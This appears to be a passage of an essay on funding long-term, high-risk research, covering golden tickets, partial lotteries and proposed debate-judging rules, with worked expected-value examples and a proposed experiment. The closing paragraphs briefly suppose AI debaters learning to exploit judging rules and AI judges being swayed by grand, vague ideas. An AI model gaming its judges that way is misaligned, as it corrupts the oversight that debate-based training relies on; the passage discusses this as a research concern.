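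Denmark's Villum Foundation has used tickets since 2017. Three reviewers rate each proposal without knowing who wrote it, and a reviewer can cast one "decisive vote". The vote doesn't quite guarantee funding, because the foundation screens the applicants' CVs first and then "strives to grant" the applications that receive these votes, according to its *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025).

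Stephan and Franzoni (2023), in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH*, report that the Villum programme allocates 15% of its budget through tickets. About half the proposals that won this way would have been funded on their scores anyway. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation has also used tickets, and none of the proposals that won through them would have been funded on their scores.

The difference may depend on when reviewers use their tickets. In *Wildcard in the review panel*, Feliciani distinguishes tickets that reviewers use before they know their colleagues' opinions from tickets they use during or after the meeting. Reviewers who decide early are less open to influence, but may waste their tickets on proposals that would have won anyway. They can avoid this by waiting, but may then lose the courage to support an idea that everyone else in the room has just criticised.

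Feliciani and colleagues simulated how golden tickets might change a panel's choices. Franzoni and Veugelers report that in these simulations golden tickets, and sometimes partial lotteries, helped bold proposals avoid the penalty they suffer when panels meet. But the results depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave, so they can't show whether real reviewers would use their tickets on neglected ideas, fashionable ones or their friends' work.

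Real evidence will accumulate slowly because tickets decide so few grants. The Villum programme funded 51 researchers in 2022. If tickets accounted for 15% of those grants, they decided about eight and changed the outcome for about four. At that rate, collecting 100 such cases would take 25 years. Feliciani sees no solution to this, though several funders could pool their results.

Wang tried a quicker test, using 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected. Wang compared several ways the conference could have chosen extra papers to accept each year, equal in number to 10% of those it did accept. One was to take the papers with the highest average scores. Another imitated a golden ticket by taking papers that one reviewer had rated far higher than the other reviewers did, after adjusting for the average score.

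Papers with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher by citations than papers drawn at random. Papers with a single strong supporter ranked 1.1 points lower than the random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers. Both papers in each pair had the same average score, but only one had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The papers with such a reviewer were cited about as often as those without. So one reviewer's enthusiasm seems to have contained no useful information beyond what it added to the average.

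This is a serious but not decisive challenge to golden tickets. None of the reviewers had a ticket to use. Someone who can rescue only one proposal may think harder about it than someone filling in a score, and may draw on knowledge that the score leaves out. Wang also measured average citations, whereas a ticket is meant to catch the rare proposal that turns out to be enormously valuable. Wang counted citations for only two or three years, which is too short to judge the most novel papers. The test also used finished papers, so it has little bearing on promises about 2041.

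Still, Wang's comparison is a sensible standard. A funder with money for ten more grants can always give them to the ten proposals that narrowly missed funding, so golden tickets are worth having only if they do better than that. The NSF may soon provide some evidence, since its budget request for the 2027 financial year proposes trials.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder picks the winners from among them at random. Some funders use the draw only for proposals near the funding line, where small differences in score mean little. The Swiss National Science Foundation has done this for postdoctoral fellowships, and the British Academy also uses partial lotteries.

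The Novo Nordisk Foundation announced a three-year trial of partial lotteries for two kinds of grant, one worth about $500,000 and the other about $800,000. Mesa, in *Q&A*, reports that these grants make up about 10% of the foundation's funding for research projects, and that the foundation hoped to reduce both conscious and unconscious bias. In January 2026 Franzoni and Veugelers wrote that the effects of partial lotteries were still being tested. Funders have so far published more about how lotteries work than about what the winners achieved.

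A draw can help bold proposals by removing the last round of discussion, in which one determined critic can get a proposal rejected. It also gives a proposal that divided the reviewers the same chance as one they all found fairly good, as long as their average scores are similar.

But a lottery can choose only among proposals that reviewers have already passed. Suppose a funder receives 100 bold proposals and 100 conventional ones of equal merit, and reviewers pass 20 of the bold ones and 40 of the conventional ones. If the funder then draws half of those that passed, it will fund about 10 bold proposals and 20 conventional ones. The draw gives every passed proposal the same chance, so it preserves the reviewers' bias. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where the penalty for novel work appeared only after panels met, a draw might remove most of that penalty. It would remove much less at a funder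 whose reviewers already mark novel work down when they read it alone.

The most informative results so far come from Austria's 1000 Ideas programme, which the Austrian Science Fund started in 2019. It awards €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. A board checks whether each anonymous proposal is risky and plausible, an international jury decides which deserve funding, and a draw helps to choose the winners. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation that compared the programme with the fund's ordinary grants.

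Winners' earlier citations mattered less in 1000 Ideas than in the ordinary programme, and signs of novel or interdisciplinary work mattered more. Citations to the resulting papers also varied more widely. About a quarter of the winners said their projects had not achieved their original aims, though most still published something. Such failures are to be expected in a programme for risky research, and success in every project would suggest that the applicants had chosen safe ones.

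Vingre attributes the change in who won to the lottery, but 1000 Ideas also hid applicants' names, told everyone in advance that failure was acceptable, and gave smaller, shorter grants. Even without a lottery, a jury that doesn't know who wrote a proposal can't give much weight to the applicant's citations. A wider spread of citations is valuable only if the best results are good enough to make up for the failures, and the evaluation doesn't show whether they are.

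Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, would go further and draw winners at random, without any competition between proposals. This would save a great deal of time and remove reviewers' biases, but it would also discard what reviewers know. In Wang's study, papers chosen by average score went on to do better than papers chosen at random, even among those the conference had rejected. Nauta (2026), in *Lottery proposals*, makes the objection with a parody proposal to end global warming and bring about world peace with chips that communicate by "coherent compassion waves". A pure lottery might fund this proposal, which any competent reviewer would reject.

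### A very small share of the money

None of these methods can make much difference while funders allocate so little money through them. Stephan and Franzoni calculate that the NIH's Pioneer Award, which gives about seven scientists a year $700,000 annually for five years, takes about 0.15% of the budget the NIH spends on outside researchers. Franzoni and Veugelers mistakenly give that figure for all four of the NIH's programmes for risky research, of which the Pioneer Award is one. The four together take a larger share, though Stephan and Franzoni still call them a fraction of NIH funding.

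The 0.15% figure is approximate even for the Pioneer Award. It assumes 49 awards, but seven new awards a year, each lasting five years, makes 35 at any one time. With overheads, those would cost about $37 million, or 0.11% of the $34.4 billion budget.

Only about 5% of applicants win, which may discourage people from applying. It could also bring back the caution that these programmes are meant to avoid, since a panel that must reject 19 out of 20 proposals will find some fault in nearly all of them. According to DORA (2025), the Volkswagen Foundation's programme for bold ideas funded an even smaller share, making 183 grants from more than 5,000 applications (less than 4%).

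### Favouritism and accountability

A manager or ticket holder who needs nobody's agreement can also give money to friends. Hiding applicants' names helps, as at the Villum Foundation, but in a small field a reviewer can often guess who wrote a proposal. A scheme like HHMI's can't hide names, because it chooses people. Only universities that HHMI has invited can nominate candidates, so a brilliant scientist elsewhere has no chance. Azoulay and colleagues note that a public agency has to spread its money more widely and can defend a choice of projects to politicians more easily than a choice of people.

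Lotteries are better protected against favouritism, because nobody can influence a fair draw. Applicants seem to accept lotteries. When New Zealand's Health Research Council used one after an initial review, applicants supported it by about two to one.

It is hard to hold one person accountable for a decision without making that person cautious. Suppose a reviewer can fund one project a year without the other reviewers' agreement, and each year picks one with a 2% chance of enormous success. After ten years, there is an 82% chance that all ten projects will have failed, even if each was an excellent bet. If the funder judged reviewers by their projects' results, the reviewers would soon start to pick safer projects.

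A funder could instead check what it can observe at the time. It could ask ticket holders to declare any connection with the applicant and explain in writing why they expect the panel to undervalue the proposal. It could also count how many tickets go to proposals that would have won anyway. Reviewers would still have to give reasons, but they wouldn't have to persuade anyone before the project got its money.

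Most of these schemes also help novel research more than slow research. A golden ticket or a lottery win might get the ion transport theorists their first grant, but when it ran out they would have to compete again with twelve years to go. HHMI's second review, which is the strict one, would usually come after about ten years.

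## The case for changing the rules of debate

A funder can also keep its panels and change how they decide. This makes sense if the bias against long-term research comes from the judges' rules and not from argument itself. A judge who has to reject any claim that nobody can prove today will turn down the theory of ion transport, but might fund it under different rules.

Competitive policy debate in American schools and universities is good evidence that rules matter. Its conventions reward speculation so heavily that students routinely argue about human extinction.

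### How debaters came to argue about extinction

Two teams of two argue over a change in government policy. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Debate 101* explains that the affirmative team proposes a plan and has the burden of proof. The affirmative team must show that there is a serious problem, that the present system can't solve it, and that the plan would. The negative team has presumption, the default verdict, on its side. According to Fiveable's *burden shifting*, presumption favours existing arrangements, so the negative team wins if neither side makes a clearly stronger case. San José State University's *Government and Opposition Burdens* adds that the side proposing change can suspend presumption by making a prima facie case, one complete enough to win if nobody answers it.

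The negative team can also argue that the plan would cause a new harm, usually through a chain of steps. Or it can offer a counterplan, which Edwards defines in *Counterplans in Policy Debate* as a competing policy that is better on balance than the affirmative's plan.

Debaters still make wild claims, even though the burden of proof is on whoever wants change, because of how judges compare harms. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Start Here* teaches students to weigh magnitude, timeframe and probability, but a large enough magnitude can outweigh the other two. In *Is It More Important to Protect Rights or Avert War?*, the debate coach David Cheshier describes debaters' favourite argument for putting magnitude first. By then, they had been quoting Jonathan Schell's 1982 book on nuclear war, *The Fate of the Earth*, for almost twenty years. Schell wrote that extinction would be an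 infinite loss because it would also prevent every future generation, and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". A team can then argue that nothing else matters if it can connect its opponents' plan to nuclear war by any chain of events, however unlikely.

In The 3NR's *some notes on impacts* (2011), a debate judge reports that by the end of an average debate each team had presented at least three ways for humanity to go extinct. If a team left one unanswered, judges treated the decision as "try or die", and the merits of that team's own case became irrelevant. A former debater writes in the CTBTO Youth Group's *CYG Newsletter, June 2021* that most debaters looked for the easiest scenario to win with, which was a risk of extinction. CEDA's *Debate 101 Impacts*, a guide from an American college debate association, uses the claim that disease causes extinction as an ordinary example.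 Nobody seems to have counted how often such arguments win, but all three accounts present them as common.

Cheshier points out that the infinity argument makes decisions impossible. Putting on your left shoe first might slightly raise the chance of nuclear war, and so might putting on your right shoe first. If every chance of extinction counts as infinitely bad, a 1% chance of nuclear war is no better than a 99% chance. Schell himself denied that preventing extinction would justify every action.

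Debaters have proposed rules to control this. The 3NR suggests capping the probability of any claimed catastrophe at one in four, because the experts whom debaters quote usually say only that something "could" or "may" happen. If the opposing team then halves the chance that the plan would set off the chain of events, the overall risk falls to one in eight. But one reader replied with Schell's line about infinity, and a quarter of infinity is still infinite. Ethos Debate's *revisiting nuclear war part 1* goes further and asks judges to give absurd scenarios a probability of zero, though it admits it has no perfect definition of absurdity.

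Policy debate therefore shows that argument can favour long shots. It is weaker evidence about slow research, since a nuclear war could happen next year. It also shows that a burden of proof doesn't prevent speculation if judges will multiply any chance, however small, by an unlimited stake.

In research funding, it isn't clear who should benefit from presumption. Presumption favours the existing arrangement, which here is that the funder keeps its money. Funding either the conductivity project or the theory of ion transport would change that, so presumption is no reason to demand more proof from one team than from the other.

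### Scoring the chance and the value separately

At least six changes to the rules might help long-term research. Only one, scoring a project's chance of success separately from its value, comes from a detailed published proposal for judging research. The others are new as debate rules, though most adapt something funders or debaters already do.

In *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, Franzoni and Stephan (2021) propose that reviewers list what a project might find, give each outcome a value from 0 to 100, and estimate its probability. A computer then calculates the project's expected value, so reviewers don't give an overall score. A reviewer who sees a small chance of a very valuable result has to record both the probability and the value. With a single score, as Franzoni and Veugelers point out, that project can look the same as one that is almost certain to achieve very little.

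Reviewers also have to consider side benefits. Franzoni and Stephan discuss IceCube, a telescope buried in the ice at the South Pole to detect neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Its builders had to solve many new technical problems, so the work was likely to teach them something useful even if they never detected a neutrino from outside the solar system.

For a main outcome worth u₁ with probability P₁, and a side benefit worth u₂ with probability P₂, they calculate the project's expected value as

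u₁P₁ + u₂P₂ + (u₁ + u₂)P₁P₂

This is a mistake because the first two terms already include the case in which both outcomes happen. If both outcomes are certain and each is worth 50, the project is worth 100, but the formula gives 200. A funder should use only u₁P₁ + u₂P₂, or it will favour projects whose applicants can think of many side benefits.

The choice of scale also matters. In *Predicting Progress*, Wu (2024) describes a pilot in which the Federation of American Scientists collected 19 reviews of five life science proposals. Each proposal had two milestones. Reviewers estimated the chance of reaching each one and scored its scientific and social impact from 1 to 10, where each extra point meant twice the impact.

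For one proposal, the easier milestone had an 88% chance of success and an average scientific impact score of 6.4, while the harder one had a 36% chance and a score of 8.2. If you multiply each chance by its score, the easier milestone is almost twice as valuable. But on a scale where each point doubles the impact, a gap of 1.8 points means about 3.5 times the impact, which makes the harder milestone worth about 40% more.

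Applicants can abuse this system by writing vague milestones. Some of Wu's reviewers noticed that researchers could technically reach a milestone without achieving its purpose. This loophole makes success more likely but less valuable, and reviewers didn't know whether to judge the milestone as written or as intended. Wu concludes that applicants shouldn't write their milestones alone. A doubling scale also gives more power to a reviewer with a favourite project, because raising its score by two points quadruples its value.

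The pilot shows that reviewers can use the method without training. Leaving aside complaints about how the proposals were written, two thirds of them liked the method or thought it worth pursuing, though some felt they were guessing. The pilot had no control group, so it can't show whether the method would change which projects win. Reviewers were also predicting the scores another panel would give in 2032, but those scores will still be opinions, and 2032 is too early to judge a fifteen-year theory.

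A trial at a real funder, registered by Bento (2025) in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, could provide more evidence. It covers 133 proposals, with four reviewers for each. Three use the funder's usual form. The fourth first lists the possible outcomes, rates the value of each from 0 to 10 and gives its likelihood as a percentage, then completes the usual form without being able to go back. The team planned to finish collecting reviews in December 2025 but does not seem to have published any results.

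This design should show whether thinking about chance and value separately changes the ordinary scores that reviewers give afterwards. One weakness is that the last reviewer to join always gets the new form, and people who join late may differ from those who join early. Another is that the team will compare a ranking based on three reviewers with one based on a single reviewer, so some proposals will change places simply because one person's opinion is less reliable than an average of three.

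The scale is a bigger problem for long shots. In the earlier example, project B's payoff is a hundred times project A's. Even if a reviewer gives B the maximum value of 10 and A a value of only 1, A scores 0.8 with its 80% chance of success, while B scores 0.2 with its 2% chance. If the trial finds that the new form doesn't help long shots, the narrow scale could be the reason.

Separate scores also don't show how much evidence supports them. Franzoni and Stephan imagine two projects that are each given a 20% chance of success. One uses a method that has worked about a fifth of the time, and the other's 20% is a guess. The formula treats the two projects as equal, so Franzoni and Stephan want reviewers to flag guesses and funders to handle those projects separately.

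Better scoring won't help much if reviewers pay little attention to the proposals. The Research on Research Institute's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) describes an experiment in a Dutch competition for early-career grants of €800,000. Half the panellists, chosen at random, saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. The experimenters detected no difference in how the two groups ranked the applicants. A paragraph may be enough to judge an idea, or the panellists may have been judging mainly the person. In the second case, a funder would have to hide the CVs before new rules about argument could have much effect.

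### Proving that the measure matters

Funders could require the advocate of a measurable project to show that its measure tracks the real goal. The conductivity team would have to show, from records of earlier materials, how often a similar rise in conductivity led to a better battery. If this happened half the time, the judge would halve the project's estimated chance of producing a benefit.

Policy debaters already attack their opponents' arguments by breaking an early step in a chain of causes, which The 3NR advises because it defeats every claimed harm that depends on that step. A measurable project can be just as vulnerable to this attack, but judges may not notice because the measurement itself is solid. Google DeepMind's interpretability team follows a similar rule when it chooses proxy tasks, but nobody has tested the rule in a debate.

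An opponent could abuse the rule by repeatedly asking for more proof. The judge should therefore require a reasonable record rather than certainty, and hold the theorists' early test to the same standard. The rule would also be unfair to measurable work in a new field, where no record exists yet.

### Credit for an option nobody proposed

A debate between A and B can't lead to a better project C unless somebody mentions it. Policy debate solves this problem with counterplans, which let the negative team win by showing that the judge should do something else. DebateUS's *Policy Debate Terminology* explains that a counterplan must be better than both the affirmative's plan and any combination of that plan with all or part of the counterplan. The same test is sensible for research, because if a funder can afford both A and C, the existence of C is no reason to reject A.

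Debaters may still need a reason to look for C. In the earlier example, a debater whose opponent proposed A won 50% of the time by also proposing A and 40% of the time by proposing something less measurable. Suppose the rules add a bonus worth a quarter of a win for naming an option that nobody else has proposed, if independent assessors think it a serious contender. If they think so half the time, the bonus adds 12.5 percentage points on average. Proposing something new is then worth 52.5% of a win, slightly more than proposing A.

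The obvious abuse is to invent options that merely sound good. AI judges would assess these poorly because grand but vague ideas easily impress them. Policy debaters also use another trick, offering counterplans conditionally. DebateUS notes that the negative team often reserves the right to drop a counterplan that turns out badly and go back to defending the existing system. A research debater could likewise name ten options, see which ones the opponent answered poorly, and keep only those. To prevent these abuses, the rules could allow each side one extra option, require it to have a stated cost and a team able to do the work, and forbid withdrawing it.

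Nobody has tested such a bonus. It might achieve little with AI debaters, since different models tend to suggest the same few ideas.

### Dividing the money

The judge could choose between ways of dividing the budget instead of choosing a single project. A debater who wanted to give everything to A would then have to beat one who proposed giving 80% to A and 20% to B. B's advocate would only need to show that B deserved some of the money, even if A was the better project.

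If the funder trusts its estimates and wants the highest expected total, it has no reason to divide the money this way, because every dollar moved from A to B raises the total. The division is useful mainly because the estimates might be wrong.

Franzoni and Veugelers suggest that panels could sort proposals into groups by risk and pick some from each. They warn that this could be unfair to good proposals rejected only because the portfolio had too many like them. A funder might also give long-term research a token 2% and consider its duty done, or spread the money so thinly that no team can afford the equipment it needs.

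Scientists seem to want more variety in funded projects than average scores produce. Carson and colleagues found that scientists typically prefer to fund some projects that divide reviewers, although less so when money is tight. Accounting for this preference would change about 10% of the decisions near the funding line. But this preference isn't evidence that such projects turn out better.

### Counting what a first stage would teach

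A project that isn't worth funding in full may still deserve enough money for an early test. Franzoni and Stephan recommend different kinds of early funding depending on what reviewers don't know. If everyone agrees that success would be valuable but nobody knows how likely it is, the funder can pay for a first stage and release the rest when the team reaches a milestone. IceCube began this way, with a small grant from the US National Science Foundation to find out whether anyone could drill deep enough into the ice. If success is likely but its value is unclear, as when archaeologists start on a promising site, the funder can pay for a preliminary look and then judge the project again. If reviewers know neither how likely success is nor how valuable it would be, Franzoni and Stephan would give universities general funding to explore and let them choose the projects.

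They call these ideas untested. A judge who used them in a debate would credit a project with the value of what its first stage would reveal, even if the whole project looked like a poor bet.

Every advocate may promise an informative first year, so the judge can ask which result would make the funder stop. If the theorists can't name one, or would carry on regardless, the first stage has no value as a test. The same is true if its results could only change the estimate slightly, without reversing the decision.

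### Evidence that suits a project's age

Reviewers of protein research at the NIH once had a saying, "No crystal, no grant." Franzoni and Stephan explain that a team hoping to work out a protein's structure had very little chance of funding unless it had already grown the crystal. Established scientists could grow one with money left from an earlier grant. Newcomers had no such money, so they needed a grant to produce the evidence the panel required before funding them.

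A judge could instead demand only the evidence that a sound project of the same age would normally have. Suppose 90% of good conductivity projects and 30% of bad ones have pilot data when they apply. If a team has none, the odds that its project is good fall to a seventh of what they were (0.1/0.7). But if only 5% of good new theories and 2% of bad ones have any data, a lack of data barely changes the odds (0.95/0.98), and a judge who marks a theory down for it is making a mistake.

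Under this rule, a team whose theory kept failing could rename it every three years and ask to be judged as a beginner each time. The judge should therefore count the project's age from when the team first received money for the idea, and expect more as the project gets older. After five years with no correct prediction about any crystal, the theorists would deserve a lower score.

The four NIH programmes for risky research come close to this rule, since applicants may include preliminary data but the NIH neither expects nor requires it. But changing the official criteria may not be enough. Stephan and Franzoni report that the NIH scored the strength of preliminary results in its standard grants until 2006, and many people suspect that the overall scores still reflect it. In Gallo and Schmaling's *Peer review* (2022), a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths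 did.

### One decision under two sets of rules

Suppose a funder can afford either project A, the attempt to raise conductivity, or project B, the theory of ion transport, but not both. Under the old rules, each debater defends one project, the judge gives each an overall score, and whoever promises a distant benefit has the burden of proof.

As before, A's advocate offers an 80% chance of something worth 10, and B's advocate a 2% chance of something worth 1,000. The opponent attacks one of B's ten steps, in which a factory learns to make the new material. Nobody can prove that this will happen, so the judge lowers the chance of that step from 68% to 24%. B's chance of success falls to about 0.7% and its expected value to 7, below A's 8, so A wins.

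The other rules change this result, but scoring probability and value separately wouldn't, because the judge's doubts would still lower the probability.

B's advocate asks whether higher conductivity leads to better batteries. In the past it has done so only half the time, so A's chance of producing a benefit falls to 40% and its expected value to 4. One of the debaters then names project C, which would test hundreds of existing materials to find out what most often makes batteries fail. The judge gives it a 30% chance of producing something worth 40, for an expected value of 12.

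The theorists also offer to predict the conductivity of a simple crystal, a test that would cost a tenth of the budget. The judge thinks they have a 35% chance of getting it right. If they do, the theory's chance of eventual success rises to 2%, and if they don't, it falls to zero. This fits the judge's original estimate of 0.7%, which is 35% of 2%. The funder can pay for the test, then fund B if the prediction is right and C if it is wrong. The expected value is 0.35 × 20 + 0.65 × 12 = 14.8. If spending a tenth of the money on the test reduces the value of the later research by a tenth, the expected value falls to 13.3.

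| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 8 | 4 |
| Project B, funded in full at once | 7 | 7 |
| Project C | Nobody proposes it | 12 |
| Test the theory, then fund B or C | Not considered | 13.3 |
| Decision | Fund A | Pay for the test |

These numbers are invented, and different numbers would give a different answer. A would still win under the new rules if its measure had a good record, nobody had thought of C, and the theorists had refused to name a test. The new rules help the theory mainly because its advocates offer to find out early whether it is wrong.

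### A payoff a thousand times larger

Now suppose B's advocate claims that the theory would transform the whole energy system, making success worth 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. Even at the judge's sceptical estimate of 0.7%, B would be worth 7,000. If the judge cut B's chance of success to one in 100,000, it would still be worth 10, which is more than A was worth before anyone questioned its measure.

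Most of the new rules don't stop advocates from exaggerating payoffs, and some make it worse. Separate scoring multiplies the exaggerated payoff by whatever chance of success remains, so the first stage looks worth almost any investment if it might lead to a payoff of a million. If the judge excuses young projects from producing evidence, the advocate doesn't have to support the claim. An opponent who can name a new option will be tempted to propose project D, supposedly worth a billion. Research debaters would end up competing to describe the largest possible stakes, as policy debaters did.

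One defence is to score impact on a scale with a maximum. On the doubling scale in Wu's pilot, the highest score means 512 times the impact of the lowest, so nobody can raise a project's value a thousandfold. But reviewers then can't distinguish a very good result from something like the COVID-19 vaccines.

The judge could also ask for base rates, meaning how often comparable projects have achieved payoffs of that size. But even a record of 1,000 projects may not rule out a rare payoff large enough to matter. Suppose that, of 1,000 such projects, 20 paid off at around 1,000 units and none came near a million. If the true rate of million-unit payoffs were 0.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 projects, and a 0.3% chance of a million units is worth 3,000.

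The judge therefore also needs an assumption about how much rarer payoffs become as they get larger. If a payoff a thousand times larger is a thousand times rarer, B's chance falls from 2% to 0.002% and its expected value stays at 20, so the advocate gains nothing by exaggerating. If it is only a hundred times rarer, exaggerating still raises B's expected value tenfold. Pulling rough estimates towards those of similar projects raises the same problem. Base rates also count against anything unprecedented.

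A capped share is cruder but more reliable. Suppose the funder gives long shots at most 10% of its budget. If they are worth 20 for every 8 that safe projects produce, the funder gets 9.2 on average (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 20), instead of the 20 it would get by funding only long shots. If the long shots are all worthless, it gets 7.2 instead of the 8 it would get by funding only safe projects. The cap limits the loss from overstated claims about long shots, but gives up most of the benefit if those claims are true.

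Long shots would still compete with one another for the capped share, and the one with the biggest promises might win. To avoid this, the funder could hold a lottery among those that pass a basic check. Some advocates would try to escape the cap by overstating their chance of success, for example by claiming 11% if a long shot is defined as anything below 10%. The funder can eventually catch this, because a hundred independent projects that each have an 11% chance will almost never all fail. Exaggerated payoffs would be much harder to detect, since the funder might wait decades for a single success to compare with what was promised.

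If judges treated absurd claims as impossible, as Ethos Debate recommends, the exaggeration would stop completely. However, a claim may seem absurd to a judge only because it is unfamiliar, as happened with continental drift.

### Testing the rules

None of these rules has been shown to improve the choice of research. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, notes that few experiments have examined the causes of reviewers' decisions in general.

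| Rule | Origin | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score chance and value separately | Franzoni and Stephan | A pilot without a control group; a registered trial with no published results |
| Show that the measure tracks the goal | New proposal | Untested |
| Credit for an option nobody proposed | New proposal, based on counterplans | Untested |
| Divide the budget | Franzoni and Veugelers discuss it for panels; new as a debate rule | Untested |
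| Count what a first stage would teach | New as a debate rule, based on staged funding | Untested |
| Demand only evidence that suits a project's age | New proposal, close to some NIH practice | Untested |
| Base rates for very large payoffs | New as a debate rule, based on ordinary forecasting | Untested |
| Cap on the share for long shots | New proposal | Untested |

An experiment with real proposals could test the new rules. Forecasters would first estimate each proposal's chance of success and its value, discounted for delay. The experimenter would then pair proposals from the same field that have about the same expected value but different horizons, such as two years and fifteen. Debaters would argue for the two proposals in each pair, and each debate would be randomly assigned the old rules or the new ones.

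An unbiased judge should pick the long-horizon proposal about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the experimenter needs roughly this many debates under each set of rules:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 166

A slightly more exact formula gives about 170 debates under each set of rules, or 340 in all. These numbers assume that the debates are independent. If each judge decided ten debates, and the correlation between decisions by the same judge was 0.1, the experimenter would need about 320 debates under each set of rules.

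The result to hope for is a rise from about 35% to 50%. A rise from 50% to 65% would take the same number of debates to detect, but it would be a bad sign, because it would mean the new rules had made fair judges favour long-term work.

The experimenter should also mix in empty proposals, which sound ambitious but can't succeed. One could be made by taking a real long-term proposal and changing its early test so that the theory would pass whatever happened. The flaws would have to be subtle, since AI judges already catch obvious contradictions. Each win for an empty proposal would count as a false success. Detecting a rise in false successes from 10% to 20% would take about 200 debates with an empty proposal under each set of rules.

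Whether a higher success rate for empty proposals would be acceptable depends on how common they are. Suppose the new rules raise the success rate of genuine long-term proposals from 35% to 50% and that of empty ones from 10% to 20%. A funder that receives 100 of each will fund 15 more genuine projects and 10 more empty ones. If it receives 900 empty proposals instead of 100, it will fund 90 more empty projects for the same 15 genuine ones.

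The forecasters are the weakest part of this test. If they undervalue long-term work, the pairs won't be equal, and a judge who shares their bias will appear fair. Choosing forecasters whose earlier predictions proved accurate and giving them records of comparable projects would help. Specialists might also do better than outsiders. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, a trial registered at the Polytechnic University of Milan, will test whether reviewers who work closer to a proposal's subject are better at predicting its value to society.

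An experimenter using AI debaters would have to train them under the new rules and then rerun the test. A rule that works well at first may fail once debaters learn to exploit it, as policy debaters did with the weight that judges gave to extinction. Training also depends on the quality of the judging. One of the main assumptions Buhl and colleagues list for their debate-trained adviser is that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. Nobody yet knows whether they do when the choice is between projects that take fifteen years.
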